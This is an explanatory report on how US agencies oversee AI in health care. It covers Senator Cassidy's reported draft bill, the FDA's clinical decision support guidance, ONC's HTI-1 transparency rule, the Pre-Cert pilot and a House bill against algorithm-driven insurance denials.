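# Senator Cassidy's Draft Bill on AI in Health Care, and the House Effort to Bar AI Insurance Denials

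## What Cassidy's draft is, and who oversees AI in American health care

No single agency regulates artificial intelligence in American health care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A federal office for health information technology, known as ONC, certifies the programs that hold patients' records. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) decides what Medicare pays for. Some widely used products fall outside the authority of all three. In November 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), reportedly released a discussion draft that would change part of this arrangement.

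The draft would define how the FDA and ONC oversee AI health products, a broad term for software that uses AI in care or health administration. It would have the FDA review software on a rolling basis. It would also create a reimbursement pathway, a defined process for giving an AI tool a billing code, coverage and a payment rate.

This outline is unconfirmed. Searches up to early December 2026 found no committee release, bill text or news story about the draft. Its title, release date and any comment deadline are therefore unknown, as is the wording that would determine which products it covers and what "rolling" means in practice.

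### What a discussion draft is

A discussion draft is a proposed bill that a lawmaker publishes to collect comments before introducing it. It has no bill number and no legal force. Its sponsor can rewrite it, split it up or drop it, and Congress cannot pass it until a member introduces it.

Cassidy used this procedure in July 2026 for an overhaul of 340B, the federal program under which drug makers sell outpatient medicines at a discount to hospitals and clinics that treat many low-income patients. The Senate HELP Committee's *Chairman Cassidy Unveils Landmark Discussion Draft to Fix 340B* linked to the full text, a section-by-section summary and a one-page version, and invited comments by email until August 28. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, soon objected. Hunt, in *Senate HELP Committee Chair Cassidy Unveils 340B Discussion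 Draft*, told its members that the text contained "several concerning policies" and traced it to an investigation Cassidy had pursued for years. Groups with money at stake can press for changes at this stage, before the sponsor has committed to a text.

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act is further along than a draft. It was introduced as S. 3097, and the HELP Committee put it on the agenda for a working session on July 30, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The committee can amend the bill and send it to the full Senate. Both chambers must then pass the same text before it goes to the president.

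*Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*, a law firm's overview from spring 2026, found that Congress had passed no significant law directly addressing AI in health care. It cited oversight work and draft bills, including a general AI bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in draft form in March.

### Cassidy's position

Cassidy is a gastroenterologist who worked for many years in Louisiana's public hospital system. Cassidy's office works mainly on health legislation. In the same month as the reported AI draft, an aide promised a bill to fix the process for settling disputes over surprise medical bills (Parduhn, 2026, *Cassidy aide pledges No Surprises fix coming soon*).

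Cassidy's first long statement on AI was a white paper in September 2023. LexBlog's *Framework for the Future of AI* (2023) summarized its main point, that one set of rules will not suit every use of AI and that health uses belong under the frameworks that already govern health care. Cassidy has also been optimistic about the technology. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact*, the senator credited AI with speeding up clinical trials and cutting paperwork.

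Cassidy has long argued that the FDA claims too much authority over software that advises clinicians. Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress* covered a letter in which he accused the agency of disregarding Congress's intent. A February 2026 HELP Committee report similarly urged the FDA to stay within its statutory limits on such software and to concentrate on high-risk uses, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA Modernization Proposals Target AI Digital Tools*.

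Cassidy has been more open to new rules on patient data. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Press HHS Tech Official on AI Use in Health Records* (2026) reported that senators of both parties questioned the use of AI in health records at a hearing on March 5, 2026, and that Cassidy asked who gets to use the data from a rural doctor's practice. A draft that "defines" the FDA's role could thus narrow or widen that role. Cassidy's past statements suggest that it is more likely to narrow the role for clinicians' software, but only the text could confirm this.

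### Who decides what

Take a program that marks suspected strokes on brain scans. Four kinds of body could affect its fate, and each answers a different question.

The FDA decides whether the company may sell the program, and for what purpose. Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with exceptions that Congress wrote in 2016. The developer of a stroke program has to give the FDA evidence that the program is safe and effective, usually by comparing it with a device already on the market. The FDA's permission to sell the program does not oblige any hospital to buy it or any insurer to pay for it.

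The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) deals with the record system in which the program's results may end up. Official documents now often call it ASTP/ONC, because the national coordinator is also the assistant secretary for technology policy. Like the FDA and CMS, the office is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its head, Keane (2026), told the HELP Committee that its purpose is to improve care "through the access, exchange, and use of data". ONC writes criteria for electronic health record software and certifies products that meet them. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors without certified software risk lower Medicare payments, so the large vendors all seek it.

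The list of criteria had 60 entries in February 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2026). *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC issued a final rule in October that cut 14 criteria and revised seven. None of this work involves testing whether stroke-detection software finds strokes.

CMS decides whether Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, pays for the use of an AI tool, and how much. FDA clearance does not settle either question. AdvaMed (2026), the trade association of device makers, complained that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital technology while doing little to clarify coverage or payment. AdvaMed has a financial interest here, since its members would gain from more generous payment. But its underlying point is sound, because a hospital that earns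 nothing from a tool has less reason to buy it.

CMS also sets rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member. It has begun to use AI in its own reviews through a pilot called WISeR, in which contractors check selected services before Medicare pays. On July 16, 2026, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

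Private insurers decide what to pay for, and can decline to pay extra for a scan that AI has read. They also judge individual members' cases. Many services require prior authorization, which means the insurer will pay only if it approves the service beforehand. If the insurer concludes that the patient does not need the service, it issues a medical-necessity denial. CMS supervises these decisions for Medicare Advantage, state insurance departments for policies that insurers sell to individuals and employers, and the Department of Labor for plans that employers fund themselves.

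### Five kinds of product

Image-reading software has the clearest overseer, the FDA. Programs that look for strokes, tumors or fractures on scans are medical devices, and radiology accounts for most of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list. Payment for these products is less settled. In 2024 a group of senators led by Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds asked CMS for uniform payment standards for what they proposed calling "algorithm-based health care services". AuntMinnie's *AdvaMed urges faster reimbursement pathway for AI-enabled medtech* gave their definition, which covers only devices that the FDA has cleared, so a product would need FDA clearance to qualify for payment under the standards they wanted.

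It is harder to say who oversees clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. One example is a warning in the health record that someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA oversees some of this software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed other decision support from the agency's authority, and FDA guidance in 2022 explained which software the agency considered subject to its oversight, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*. Cassidy disagrees with where the FDA drew that boundary.

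ONC requires disclosure about the same software. As of February 2026, developers of certified record systems had to supply an "AI model card" for predictive tools. The card, which the California Attorney General's Office compared to a nutrition label, lists the tool's intended use, users and patients, its known risks, the nature of its training data and how its developer validated it. A hospital could learn from the card that a tool's training data contained few patients like its own. The hospital then decides for itself whether to use the tool, whereas FDA review can keep a product off the market.

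Ambient scribes are note-taking tools that record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the visit note. No federal agency reviews them before sale if they only document the visit. Federal privacy law covers the recordings a clinic makes, and the clinician who signs the note is responsible for its contents. A June 2025 report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, dealt with such products. *Oversight Beyond the FDA* (Pennic, 2025) described the report's subject as the fragmented rules for administrative, clinical and wellness tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Calling a scribe administrative can understate the risk, because if it leaves out an allergy or invents a symptom and the doctor misses the error, the next clinician may act on it.

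Whether a consumer chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A chatbot offered for diagnosing disease can be a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms usually is not, even though its answers may be much the same. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims, but it does not review chatbots before release.

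The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images, when it is part of a medical device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on the technology's "unique risks" (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) welcomed the approach but insisted that software outside the legal definition of a device should stay outside the framework. On that view, the ranking would not cover a general-purpose chatbot, however risky its answers.

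The federal health privacy law also leaves a gap. It binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally does not cover records that people upload to a chatbot themselves. In March 2026, lawmakers asked whether such data need federal protection. Cassidy favored "some consumer safeguards", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of health data shared with AI tools* (2026).

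Insurers' claim-review algorithms compare a treatment request with coverage criteria or data on past patients, then approve it, flag it or recommend a denial. The FDA does not review them, because insurers use them to decide on payment, not to treat patients. ONC does not certify them either. Regulators supervise the insurer's decision rather than the software behind it, so a patient who disputes a denial appeals to the plan, often with no way of knowing what part an algorithm played.

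States have written rules to address several of these gaps. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) found in December that state rules on chatbot disclosure, ambient scribes and AI in mental health differ widely. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* noted that state health laws also impose transparency and oversight duties on AI in decision support and prior authorization. Those duties may not last, because an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

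The same month, HHS asked the public in its *Request for Information* (2025) how it could speed the adoption of AI in clinical care. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that respondents wanted the department to help them evaluate tools and to coordinate its AI strategy across its agencies. A law that set the roles of the FDA and ONC would meet part of what respondents wanted, but would not by itself cover claim-review algorithms, which neither agency oversees.

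A separate effort in the House of Representatives targets those algorithms. PYMNTS's *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance* (2026) listed health insurance among the subjects of new AI bills that September. One bill introduced in the House, the Doctors Not AI Act (H.R. 10210), would require a licensed health professional to decide any denial that depends on medical judgment, according to Skeete's summary, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*. Its duties fall on insurers, not on the companies that submit software to the FDA or ONC.

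## 2016 to 2024: which health software the FDA and ONC came to oversee

The FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article whose maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The definition excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, which separates devices from drugs. Whether a product is a device depends mostly on its maker's purpose. A formula that estimates kidney function can be a device if a company sells it for diagnosing kidney disease, but not if it is part of a statistics exercise.

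Congress wrote that definition long before most hospitals kept their records on computers. In December 2016 it cut the definition back for software.

### What the Cures Act took out

The 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the older law, which excludes five kinds of software from the definition of a device. FDA staff went through all five in the agency's webinar on *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Four are fairly simple: software for running a health care facility, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease, electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers, converts or displays data from devices. The FDA had already chosen not to enforce its rules against many such products, a practice known as enforcement discretion, so the Act largely turned existing policy into law.

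The remaining exclusion covers some clinical decision support, and it has caused nearly all the trouble. A decision support function escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
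3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

The requirement of independent review came out of a lobbying campaign. Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, recounted how the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group of software developers, providers, payers and patient advocates formed in 2012, went to Congress after failing to persuade the FDA. The coalition argued that doctors are responsible for any error if they can see how the software reached its advice and judge for themselves, and that state medical boards already regulate doctors. It argued that doctors who cannot see this are depending on a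 product, which is the FDA's job to regulate.

Congress did not extend the exclusion to software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device. It also let the health secretary return an excluded function to FDA oversight. To do so, the secretary must find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and must issue a formal order after public notice and comment.

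### Testing a sepsis alert

The FDA took almost six years to settle on a reading of the four conditions. It published a draft in 2017, replaced it in 2019, and issued the final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on September 28, 2022. Guidance is not binding, but it shows companies how the agency reads the law, and few want to find out in an enforcement case whether a court would read it differently.

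Consider a program inside a hospital's record system that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a nurse when the risk is high.

A program meets the first two conditions if it uses medical information that clinicians routinely pass to each other, such as a white blood cell count, a temperature reading or a list of diagnoses. If it tracks heart rate and blood oxygen every hour, it fails both, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a "pattern". The agency did not specify how many readings make a pattern. A questioner at the webinar pointed out that the guidance's examples ranged from five consecutive heartbeat intervals to glucose readings every half hour, and asked where the line was. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA replied, as a rule of thumb, that clinicians might mention in a hallway that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but would not normally go through hundreds of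 readings.

The software's output matters more. Congress required only that the software support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and on an ordinary reading a warning of possible sepsis does that. The FDA added limits that are not in the statute's text. Under its guidance, software fails this condition if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of options, or if it supports a time-critical decision. The sepsis alert fails on both grounds, because the agency counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output and the alert supports a time-critical decision.

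A sepsis alarm would probably fail the independent-review condition too. To meet it, the FDA recommended that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how the algorithm works, which patients its development data came from and how well it performed in validation studies. A developer could supply all of that for a sepsis model, but the FDA also considered a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to study it, so even a full explanation would not satisfy the condition for an alarm.

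Software that fails any one of the criteria for exemption counts as a device, and the FDA listed an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example. The agency's examples of exempt software include a program that uses a patient's symptoms to produce a ranked list of diagnostic tests to consider, provided the clinician has time to weigh the list and can see the reasoning behind it.

An algorithm's complexity does not rule out the exclusion, and O'Leary told the webinar that even deep neural networks could qualify. The guidance as written allows this, but a developer would still have to explain the basis for each recommendation well enough for a doctor to check it, which is hard for a network with millions of parameters.

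### Why developers objected

The FDA's main reason for its narrow reading was automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. The agency reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept an answer when they see only one rather than several, and more likely still when time is short. The idea is plausible and the harm would be real, but the guidance cites only one source on the point, a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference.

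The results could look arbitrary. Software that uses a cancer patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to list the approved chemotherapy drugs could be exempt, while software that uses the same facts to name one drug is a device. A developer could therefore avoid FDA oversight by making its product less specific, even where one treatment is plainly right. The FDA made an allowance for that case in its 2026 guidance.

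The final text was also stricter than the draft. In 2019 the agency had proposed to leave some lower-risk decision support alone even where it counted as a device, and to use an international risk scale to sort products. It dropped both ideas in 2022. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reflected the view of many in the industry, but Colin Rom of the Mayo Clinic, which was developing heart-monitoring algorithms, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the policy was much the same as the draft.

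The EHR Association, a trade group for developers of record systems, raised five areas of concern about the FDA's guidance in a letter of December 6, 2022, according to Healthcare IT News' *EHR vendors ask FDA for revisions to clinical decision support software guidance*. Hospitals often write or adjust their own alerts inside a vendor's system, or buy them from someone else, and the association could not tell who would then have to comply because the guidance did not specify. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the lawyer for the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, expected the FDA to pursue vendors that sell to many institutions and leave hospitals' own tools alone, because it has traditionally kept out of the practice of medicine.

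On February 6, 2023, the coalition went further and petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance altogether. Fox's *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* lists the petition's seven grounds. Some were procedural, such as the charge that the public never had a proper chance to comment on ideas that first appeared in the final version. Others concerned capacity, as the coalition argued that the FDA would receive more submissions than it could handle. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition asked for two changes in particular: software should be free to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and supporting an urgent decision should not by itself make software a device.

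The coalition's best legal argument was that the FDA had tried to reclaim authority over risky software by interpreting the law in guidance, even though Congress had given it a procedure for doing so. That procedure is a formal order from the health secretary, which, unlike guidance, requires a finding about serious harm.

Its claim that the FDA's record showed no public health problem was weaker, because the FDA would tend to have little on record about products whose makers had never treated them as devices. In one known case, Epic and Cerner, two of the largest health record vendors, both had sepsis tools in use in 2022 that the FDA had not cleared, and a study at Michigan Medicine had found that Epic's performed worse than advertised.

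Some people in the field welcomed the guidance for that reason. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thought it could protect patients from software that does not work or that fails some groups of patients. Suchi Saria, who runs Bayesian Health, a company with its own sepsis alert, said hospitals had been left to rely on published studies, which did not exist for every product. Saria expected FDA review to slow new tools down but to help Bayesian Health overall. A company that already has good evidence benefits when its competitors have to produce evidence too.

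The practical effect is less clear, and a developer could read the whole guidance without learning whether its product was a device. The FDA told MedTech Dive that it had discretion over when to act. At the webinar, its staff said they would not enforce device rules against simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as risk scores from clinical guidelines, although the guidance classed risk scores as device outputs. Mark Sendak of Duke University asked how many hours or days made a decision "time-critical" and learned there was no single cutoff.

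### ONC's rule on predictive tools

ONC approached much the same software from the other side, by asking what the people using a tool could find out about it.

More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use products certified under the office's program, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The office can therefore affect nearly every hospital in the country by adding a condition for certification, without issuing any order to the hospitals.

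The office set such a condition in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule published on January 9, 2024 and usually called HTI-1. The rule replaced the program's older criterion for clinical decision support with one for "decision support interventions" and created a category of predictive tools. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quoted the core of the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". This includes a sepsis model that has learned from past patients' records, but not a fixed reminder that a vaccination is due.

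The rule took effect on March 11, 2024, and vendors had to comply from December 31, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. It required vendors to manage the risks of predictive tools and to disclose information about the tools. From January 1, 2025, clinicians would be able to send feedback on alerts and, for many of the tools in their records, to see how each had been developed, according to ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024).

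The information later known as the AI model card was most useful to a hospital before it switched on a tool such as a sepsis alert. Staff could check whether the developer meant the alert for emergency departments or general wards, and whether it had tested the model on patients from other hospitals or only on the kind of data used to build it. They could also compare the developer's stated risks with their own experience, for instance if nurses were getting so many false alarms that they had begun to ignore them. Staff still needed a local test to learn how the alert performed on their own patients, which small rural hospitals often can't run, unlike large teaching hospitals.

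### Overlaps and gaps

A sepsis alert sold as part of a certified record system now fell under both FDA and ONC oversight. The FDA's guidance treated it as a device, and ONC's rule required its developer to disclose how it worked. The duplication was clearest for decision support software that developers hoped to keep exempt from device regulation, because the FDA's recommendations for independent review covered much of the same information as ONC's disclosures: the intended users and patients, the data behind the model, and its validation.

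The EHR Association was still objecting in July 2025. HLTH (2025) reported its complaints that "dual oversight" involving the certification program went beyond what the Cures Act allowed, and that the FDA's guidance had "a chilling effect" on investment. The association's members pay for the paperwork, some of which was repetitive. But ONC's rule was no substitute for FDA review because it set no minimum level of performance, so a vendor could disclose poor validation results and keep its certification.

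Other products had neither kind of oversight. DLA Piper noted that HTI-1 applied only to certified health IT, not to health care software in general. A separate program that a doctor opens in a web browser could meet the FDA's four conditions for exemption and also fall outside ONC's rule. To keep its exemption, the program would still have to show doctors the basis for its advice, but no agency would review it unless someone complained. Tools that hospitals built for themselves were in a similar position, because the FDA has traditionally left medical practice alone.

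Christina Silcox of the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy told MedTech Dive that these tools are often used without patients' knowledge and that nothing in the FDA's guidance suggested anyone would have to tell them. HTI-1 did not change that, since its disclosures went to the users of record systems rather than to patients.

### Cassidy's white paper

Cassidy published *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* on September 6, 2023, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate HELP Committee and his party was in the minority. The paper is the fullest account of his thinking before the reported draft. The committee's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2024), the printed record of a November 2023 hearing, reproduces it.

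Cassidy argued against a single set of rules for AI. He pointed out that the federal government has no department of software, because regulators already deal with software in power plants, airplanes and X-ray machines. He wanted Congress to create something new only where existing law fails. The American Academy of Audiology read the paper as inviting Congress to fill gaps in the FDA's ability to regulate AI devices.

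Cassidy described two problems with the FDA's regulation of devices. The first was that products that rely on AI face very different levels of scrutiny before sale, depending on whether they meet the device definition, fall under a statutory exclusion or benefit from enforcement discretion. The second was that the agency reviews a product at a single point in time, which works better for a scalpel than for software that its maker keeps improving. He thought Congress might need to make "targeted updates" to the law. The first problem fairly describes what had happened to decision support, although Congress had created some of the unevenness itself with the 2016 exclusions.

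The paper recounted the 2021 criticism of Epic's sepsis tool, concluded that clinicians can rely too heavily on algorithms, and presented the 2022 guidance as the FDA's response. That is probably not the full explanation. The agency had been drafting the guidance since 2017, and O'Leary had said it was not about any single disease.

Cassidy had questions about liability but no proposal. If an AI product misses a cancer, the injured patient might have a claim against the original developer, the company that last modified the software, or the doctor who trusted it. Liability is harder to assign when products change after sale, because the version that failed may never have been tested. He asked who should be liable for unsafe uses, who should decide which uses are safe, and whether a regulator or a private body could take on some of the responsibility. He argued that without predictable answers,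 doctors and hospitals would hesitate to adopt the tools.

Cassidy also wrote in the paper that he expected insurers to save time and money with AI, but that Congress must make sure they do not use it to deny patients needed care. He proposed no rule on such denials, the subject of the later House bills.

Cassidy asked for comments on his white paper by September 22. CHIME, an association of health IT executives, summarized the paper the day it was released, in *Key Takeaways from Sen. Cassidy's White Paper on AI* (2023). Hospital groups replied on the last day of the comment period. The American Hospital Association submitted its *AHA RFI Response to Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* (2023) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals, health systems and other organizations, and the Federation of American Hospitals (2023) praised Cassidy's leadership in its own letter. Hospitals had a stake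 in the outcome because they buy these tools, build some themselves, and could be sued when one fails.

### The November 2023 hearing

A HELP subcommittee took up AI in health care on November 8, 2023. Cassidy is not listed as present, but Roger Marshall, the subcommittee's senior Republican, quoted the white paper and entered it into the record. The chairman, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Congress to act before the technology spread further. He compared AI with social media, which in his view had grown without safeguards.

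Among the witnesses, Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins warned mainly that AI could help someone create a dangerous virus. Kenneth Mandl of Harvard asked for better data, so that developers could train AI on the full diversity of the population and others could monitor its effects. Keith Sale, a physician executive at the University of Kansas Health System, thought AI would free clinicians from paperwork but worried about complacency. He said that doctors already copy old errors forward in electronic records and that AI could spread them further.

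The most concrete testimony concerned software that neither the FDA nor ONC oversaw. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who helps older people in Wisconsin, described an 81-year-old client called Jim. His doctors wanted him to have 30 days of rehabilitation in a nursing facility after pneumonia. His insurer's contractor used an algorithm that predicted a stay of 14.2 to 17.8 days. The denial arrived on day 16 and coverage ended two days later. Jim went home on day 25 because he feared the bills, although his records showed it was not safe. His family won after two appeals.

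The contractor said people made the final decision and used the prediction only as a guide. Huberty replied that, if so, those people had overlooked a choking episode, unsafe oxygen levels and a patient who could not climb the three steps to his door. Her agency had gone from handling one or two such cases a year to one or two a week, and won 90 percent of its appeals.

Those figures come from people who sought legal help, so they cannot show how often the algorithm was wrong overall. Huberty extrapolated her estimate of hundreds of thousands of incorrect denials nationwide from total enrollment in this type of insurance. Jim's case is still good evidence that having a human reviewer does not guarantee a real review. Huberty asked for patients to be able to see clearly how such tools work, for compensation when the tools are wrong, and for penalties on insurers and their contractors. Neither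 the Cures Act exclusions nor HTI-1, which ONC was about to publish, would have given her clients any of these.

The argument over decision support continued in the Senate. A letter to FDA Commissioner Robert Califf, posted online by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), accused the agency of ignoring the exemption Congress had written for decision support that supplements a provider's care and does not direct it. Cassidy takes the same position. The FDA's own test is similar, since it excludes software that replaces or directs a clinician's judgment. Cassidy and the FDA disagree about whether a "possible sepsis" alarm directs a doctor or only informs one, and the 2016 law does not define either word.

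## 2017 to 2025: how the FDA tried to review software that keeps changing

The FDA has three main ways to authorize the sale of software that counts as a device. All three date from a time when devices rarely changed much after they went on sale.

### The three routes to market

Federal law has sorted devices into three classes by risk since 1976. For a moderate-risk device, the developer usually files a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The developer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new stroke-detection program can therefore use an older one as its predicate. A 510(k) often involves no clinical trial, as the Bipartisan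 Policy Center noted in *Accelerating the Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its comments to HHS.

De Novo classification is for products of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA judges the product on its own evidence and sets "special controls", requirements that later products of the same type must also meet. Those later products can use the 510(k) route. Developers complain that the FDA can ask for nearly as much clinical data for a De Novo request as for the riskiest devices, according to *Patients and Families First*, a Senate HELP Committee report on reforming the agency.

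The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, and cannot rely on its similarity to an earlier product.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covered a July 2026 study of the 1,430 products on the FDA's public list of AI devices through the end of 2025, of which 1,376, or 96 percent, had come through 510(k). The software vendor IntuitionLabs found the same share among the 1,614 entries on the list in September 2026. An earlier count of 1,247 devices, in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, put De Novo at 3 percent and premarket approval at 1 percent. The 510(k) route is also the norm for devices in general, and the HELP Committee estimates that about 99 percent of all devices use it.

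Review time is measured in two ways. "FDA days" count only the time a submission is under review at the agency. Total time also includes the days a company spends answering the agency's questions. The FDA agrees with the industry on goals for both, and the industry pays fees toward the cost of review.

For premarket approval, the FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications within 180 FDA days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel. It met the 180-day limit in 71 of its first 73 decisions on applications from fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). For De Novo requests, it aims to decide 70 percent within 150 FDA days. For 510(k)s, the goal for average total time fell from 128 days in fiscal 2023 to 112 in fiscal 2025, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* by Innolitics, a consultancy. Innolitics expects the next fee agreement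 to start again at 128 days in 2028 and advises companies to plan for about four months.

The FDA does better on its goals for its own review time than on those for total time. Its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 showed that it missed one goal for submissions from fiscal 2024, on total time for 510(k)s, and one for submissions from fiscal 2023, on total time for premarket approvals. Neither review time nor total time includes the months or years a company spends gathering evidence before it applies.

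### Why a retrained model fits badly

The FDA's permission covers the version the agency reviewed. A company can make minor fixes afterward if it documents them. It needs a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". If the device has premarket approval, the company files a supplement instead.

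Supplements already make up much of the work on high-risk devices. In 2025 the FDA approved 41 new premarket approval applications and 2,210 supplements, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. Many supplements concern materials, labels or sterilization rather than software.

Retraining is harder to classify than a new label. Retraining a model on fresh data may change its answer to any scan, including scans it used to read correctly. Accuracy can rise overall but fall for children or for images from an older scanner. A developer would struggle to argue that retraining could not significantly affect safety, so each round may need its own submission. A company that retrained every three months and waited four months for each decision would have a new version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

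The developer can avoid this by leaving the model alone, but an unchanged model may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and start treating different patients.

The HELP Committee's report warned that a growing number of updates could overwhelm the FDA, and suggested that Congress change or supplement the existing routes. The Bipartisan Policy Center reported that some manufacturers had dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA review, and that others had designed products to fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. These problems are real, but a software company can send an update to every customer overnight, and a bad one can harm patients in many hospitals before anyone notices. That is a good reason for someone to check important changes before release. The FDA has struggled to find a way to do this without treating every new version as a new product.

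### Pre-Cert: vetting the developer

The agency's first idea was to look less at each product and more at the company that made it. It launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA planned to appraise a company's "organizational excellence", then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale. Any such review would be shorter than usual. The FDA would then use data on the product's real-world performance to check that it remained safe and effective.

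Nine companies took part. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more.

The agency described its tests in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), its final report on the pilot. In the first test, staff returned to submissions they had already reviewed and tried replacing some of the usual software documents with an appraisal of the company. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was certified or a detailed report on the appraisal. A short summary worked worst, because it left reviewers with more questions than it answered.

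In the second test, companies volunteered new products that were going through De Novo review, and the FDA compared the normal review with a mock application based on the company's appraisal. Every submission still went through a traditional route. The eventual program was meant to give precertified developers more freedom to launch software without a full product review. The pilot never did this, although the HELP Committee's report describes precertified developers as having had that freedom.

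The agency did gather 250 performance measures from the appraisals and sort most of the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks to earlier versions. Brendan O'Leary, then acting head of the FDA's digital health center, said that companies set up to release updates continuously "are also able to fix problems faster when they happen", according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*.

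But the FDA had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. It also concluded that appraising a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the product itself for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it had not worked out which could safely go without further review.

Existing law also limited the pilot. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only to De Novo products, so few devices were available to test. Any special controls it wrote for a participant's product would also have applied to later equivalent products from companies outside the pilot. It could not make participants hand over information that existing law did not require. In September 2022 the FDA concluded that its model was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and suggested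 that Congress create a new approach alongside the existing routes. At least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority and felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

New legal authority would have solved only part of the problem. Pre-Cert assumed that a well-run company reliably makes safe products, and a pilot with nine volunteer companies and few eligible devices could not test that. If Congress revived the idea, it would still need to find out whether the assumption is true.

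### Change control plans: approving updates in advance

A narrower idea did become law. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that a developer could describe future changes in its initial application, and the agency could approve them along with the product. Congress adopted this on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

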